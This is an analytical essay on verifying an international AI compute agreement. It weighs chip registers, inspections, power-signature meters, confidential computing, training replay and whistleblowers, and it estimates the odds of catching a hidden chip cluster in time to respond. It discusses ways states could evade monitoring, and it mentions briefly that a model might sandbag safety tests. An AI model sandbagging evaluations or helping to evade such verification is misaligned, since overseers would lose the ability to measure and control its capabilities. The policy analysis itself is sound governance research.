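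They would count the chips' work because the alternatives are harder to follow. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space. Companies would declare what chips they own and what they do with them, and a verifier would then have to answer four questions:

- Did the company do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did its known data centres do anything else?
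- Does anyone have a data centre that nobody declared?

A cheat will look for the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, the whole system offers about 30 per cent protection. Better tests of declared models would add almost nothing until inspectors got better at finding hidden chips.

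### Counting and finding the chips

A chip register would record the owner and location of every advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could check a random sample rather than every chip. If a country registers 2 million chips and secretly moves 1 per cent of them, inspectors who look for 300 chips chosen at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The same sample would be enough for a register of 20 million, because the chance of detection depends on the share of chips moved.

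This check cannot reveal chips that were never on the register. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts total production at 20.2 million chips and finds that 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, and nobody has shown that one exists. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell an inspector where it is or what it is being used for. The most powerful gaming chips are another gap, because they are nearly as capable as some specialised AI chips.

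Satellites can photograph large data centres under construction, and infrared images may reveal their waste heat. Electricity companies could report unexplained demand. But a government can put a data centre underground or inside an ordinary factory, or divide the work among many small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that searchers could not be completely sure of finding even a hidden site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, although hiding one that large would be difficult.

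Concealment can create new evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that a state might put a data centre under water to hide it from satellites, but few companies have built one there, and somebody at one of them might reveal the project.

Inspectors can visit a suspicious site without any new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use but notes that it is labour-intensive and leaves gaps between visits. Inspectors could borrow methods from the IAEA, such as sealed cameras and visits during construction to check for secret rooms. The strictest audits, which would add continuous monitoring and destroy sample chips to examine them, are not yet feasible.

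Military data centres are a particular problem. Scher and colleagues suggest less invasive checks for sensitive sites, which would make a treaty easier to sign, but they recognise that other countries might consider this unfair. A government that wanted to cheat would also know to put the forbidden work at those sites. Governments may fear that a list of data centres would become a list of targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

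### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't tell by looking whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Electricity use is a clue, because in most large training runs thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, so the power they draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

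*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter, separate from the chips, that can recognise this rhythm even when a developer hides training among permitted work. The best disguise in the study still escaped detection after a day in about one run in seven. It also needed 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model, so a one-year training run would take nearly two years. These results are encouraging for a simple device, but they apply only to training in which the chips keep in step. Someone might find an efficient training method that leaves no rhythm.

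Approved software on the chips could also keep a signed record of everything they did. A security feature called secure boot prevents a chip from starting with any other software. This would give the verifier the most complete information of any method, but only if the chips were trustworthy. American inspectors would have to trust records from Chinese chips, and vice versa.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are fairly optimistic about using confidential computing, a related feature that some leading chips already have. It lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. But Baker and colleagues expect the current versions to be easy to hack. A graduate student with a laptop broke the security of a certified Intel component in 2020, and companies found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions of such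 technology in 2024. Baker and colleagues' caution seems justified, because the attacker would be a government that owned the chips and could work on them in private for months. Fixing a hardware flaw might mean replacing millions of chips, and 4 million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid part of this problem. A network tap records a sample of the data that passes between chips, and both governments can help design it and take copies apart. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of concentrated work to design, build and install. That looks optimistic for the most thorough version, which Baker and colleagues say would require changes to secret, tightly integrated equipment around the chips and might need one device per chip.

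### Repeating part of a training run

A company could prove that it trained a model as declared by letting a verifier repeat small parts of the work:

1. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, along with the data and code it is using.
2. It gives the verifier a short code calculated from each file. The code doesn't reveal what is in the file, but it will no longer match if the company changes the file later.
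3. The verifier chooses a few stretches of the training at random.
4. A data centre that both sides guard repeats those stretches from the saved copies.
5. If each repetition ends close to the company's next saved copy, the record is probably genuine.
6. The verifier adds up the computing that all the declared work needed and compares it with what the power meters suggest the chips actually did.

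The last step is needed because a company could submit an accurate record of one training run while conducting another. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, and its declared work accounts for 80 per cent of what the chips could have done in 90 days. The remaining 20 per cent would allow about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Even with power meters accurate to within 5 per cent, the same site could hide about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or nearly 20 times the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. A verifier with such meters could enforce a much higher limit, but would need other evidence to enforce this one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses a limit on training operations, but only as a substitute for restricting dangerous AI directly, which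 would be ideal. Researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to say exactly what a direct restriction would mean.

Companies may also be able to invent convincing records of training that never happened, and researchers are still developing tests for such fakes. Even a genuine record doesn't show that the model is harmless. The model might do worse on a safety test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

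The shared data centre would release little information, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". This is close to Drexler's proposal, since the verifier learns what a system can't do without learning how to make it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing governments or companies to reveal secrets. But both governments would have to trust the building, its computers and everyone who worked there.

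### People who know

Large AI projects involve many people, and any of them might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people on OpenAI's published list of contributors to GPT-4, which excludes Microsoft staff, and 1,254 on Google's list for Gemini. An agreement could let employees see part of what their employer had declared, guarantee them regular private meetings with inspectors, and pay them for accurate reports. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies would keep spying and intercepting communications, which they can do without anyone's permission.

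Suppose 300 people know about a forbidden project, and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 78 per cent. That falls to about 14 per cent if AI does most of the research and only 30 people need to know, or if 300 people know but fear of prison cuts each person's chance of revealing it to 0.05 per cent. The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows that a frightened workforce can keep a secret for a long time, even across dozens of facilities.

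Baker and colleagues mention that governments could require AI engineers to be trained to refuse forbidden work and report it. But somebody would first have to verify that the AIs had this training and that nobody had removed it.

### What would work now

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and spot checks | Chips missing from declared sites | Needs agreement more than new technology | Older chips and chips that nobody registered |
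| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Usable now | Small, scattered or disguised sites |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips and rooms | Usable now | Labour, and gaps between visits |
| Power meters | Training hidden among permitted work | Promising research; needs wider testing | Training without a regular rhythm |
| Security features on chips | Exactly what each chip did | Some features exist, but not securely enough | Hacking, and distrust of the maker |
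| Network taps | Undeclared work in known data centres | Needs development | May require redesigned equipment |
| Repeating parts of training | False declarations | Needs shared data centres and better tests | Invented records |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any kind of violation | Usable now | Loyalty, fear and small teams |

Most methods that governments could use immediately involve finding chips or persuading people to talk. Finding out exactly what known chips are doing requires equipment that is still under development. Governments could therefore verify compliance with an order to switch off all large data centres much sooner than with a rule that allowed some uses and banned others, but the order would cost far more to obey.

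Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can reliably verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort, even if developers can spread training across many small sites and algorithms improve quickly. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years. The promise to keep people involved in major military operations, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, would therefore be very hard to check.

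Work on the scale required has hardly begun. Baker and colleagues identify a $4.1 million round of grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and funding announced in 2025 for a wider group, expected to total $2 million to $10 million. By comparison, four American technology companies planned to spend roughly $725 billion in 2026.

### A hidden cluster

Suppose a government signs the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues but hides 10,000 H100 chips. At $30,000 each, they cost $300 million. Assume each chip performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The site then needs 14 megawatts, an amount a large factory could plausibly use.

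In a year, the cluster could perform

10,000 × (5 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

That is about 160 times the treaty's limit and 40 times what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. The first violation would come much sooner:

| Hidden chips | Power | Operations in a year | Time to pass the treaty's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 23 days |
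| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 5.6 hours |

No inspector is likely to catch the 10,000-chip cluster within two days. But passing the limit does not by itself produce a dangerous system.

The chance of missing the cluster for a whole year depends on how often each detection method fails and whether the methods fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that chip tracking has a 60 per cent chance of missing it, satellites and electricity records 70 per cent, and informants and spies 50 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a government that controls the chip importer, the electricity company and the security service could defeat all three with one well-run operation. If the failures overlap as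 much as possible, the chance of missing the cluster rises to 50 per cent.

Inspectors can also discover that something is wrong without seeing a secret cluster. A treaty could make refusing an inspection a violation, as nuclear agreements do in effect. A government would then have to let the inspectors in or openly break the rules.

### Why the hiding place gets smaller

Better algorithms would make the same project easier to hide. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, after two years a government could get the result of our 10,000-chip run from about 1,100 chips, using 1.6 megawatts instead of 14. After about six years, the 16 chips that anyone could keep unmonitored under the treaty would be enough for the same year-long project, and the hacker in the basement would be a serious problem, as Drexler feared.

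Six years is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether algorithms will keep improving at that rate, and the treaty would try to slow their improvement by restricting research. But Baker and colleagues also doubt that checks on computing can hold back a particular ability forever. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Their position is close to that of Drexler, who wanted to delay dangerous technologies selectively until his shields were ready.

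A government may also start with an existing model. If that model provides nine-tenths of the training a dangerous system needs, the 10,000-chip cluster could finish in about five weeks instead of a year. There are many strong models that anyone can download, and a government could have secretly kept a better one from before the agreement. Either kind of model could also help with the research.

Running an existing model can take far fewer chips than training it did, so if a dangerous model already exists, inspectors must track copies of its files as well as large clusters. The equipment Baker and colleagues describe might eventually track copies on monitored chips by keeping the files encrypted everywhere else, but it could not recall copies that had already got out. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will become harder the longer AI advances before governments reach an agreement.

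### Warning early enough to respond

An agreement can survive some undetected cheating as long as nobody can gain a decisive advantage before the others respond. In a 1989 assessment of START, the nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation, American officials similarly distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

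*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this test to an AI pause. In its model, a leader stops and a follower may secretly continue until it reaches the leader's old position. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at once. But chips continue to accumulate during the pause, so a follower that started after a year would need only 8.6 months, and one that started after two years only 5.7. A plan that allows eight months for detection and response would therefore be good enough in the first year but fail during the second, even if everyone had obeyed the agreement until then.

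We can combine these times with the hidden cluster. If the chance of missing it for a year is 21 per cent, and the risk of discovery is the same each month, the chance of finding it soon enough to respond is:

| When the cheating begins | Time to catch up | Response takes four months | Response takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 12 months | 65% | 76% |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 45% | 63% |
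| After two years | 5.7 months | 20% | 46% |

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agreement worked if timely discovery was more likely than not. If a response takes four months, the chance of timely discovery under this agreement starts above 50% and falls below it within a year. If a response takes one month, the chance stays above 50% until some time in the second year. The members could plan to end the pause earlier, improve their monitoring, or limit the production of new chips so that the time to catch up shrinks more slowly.

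A quick response is valuable only if the alarm is real, and much of the evidence will be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments first ask for an explanation, then demand a closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of the suspected chips, and only then turn to penalties. Each step reduces the risk of punishing an innocent country but uses up some of the time shown in the table. Governments can save time by agreeing in advance on the steps and how long each may take.

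Being ready to respond quickly can help more than better detection. After two years, halving the annual chance of missing the cluster would raise the chance of discovering it in time only from 20 to 28 per cent, while cutting the response time from four months to one would raise it to 46 per cent. The response might be sanctions, sabotage or a return to the race. To be able to return to the race, a state has to keep its chips, staff and plans ready throughout the pause, even if that makes its rival doubt its sincerity.
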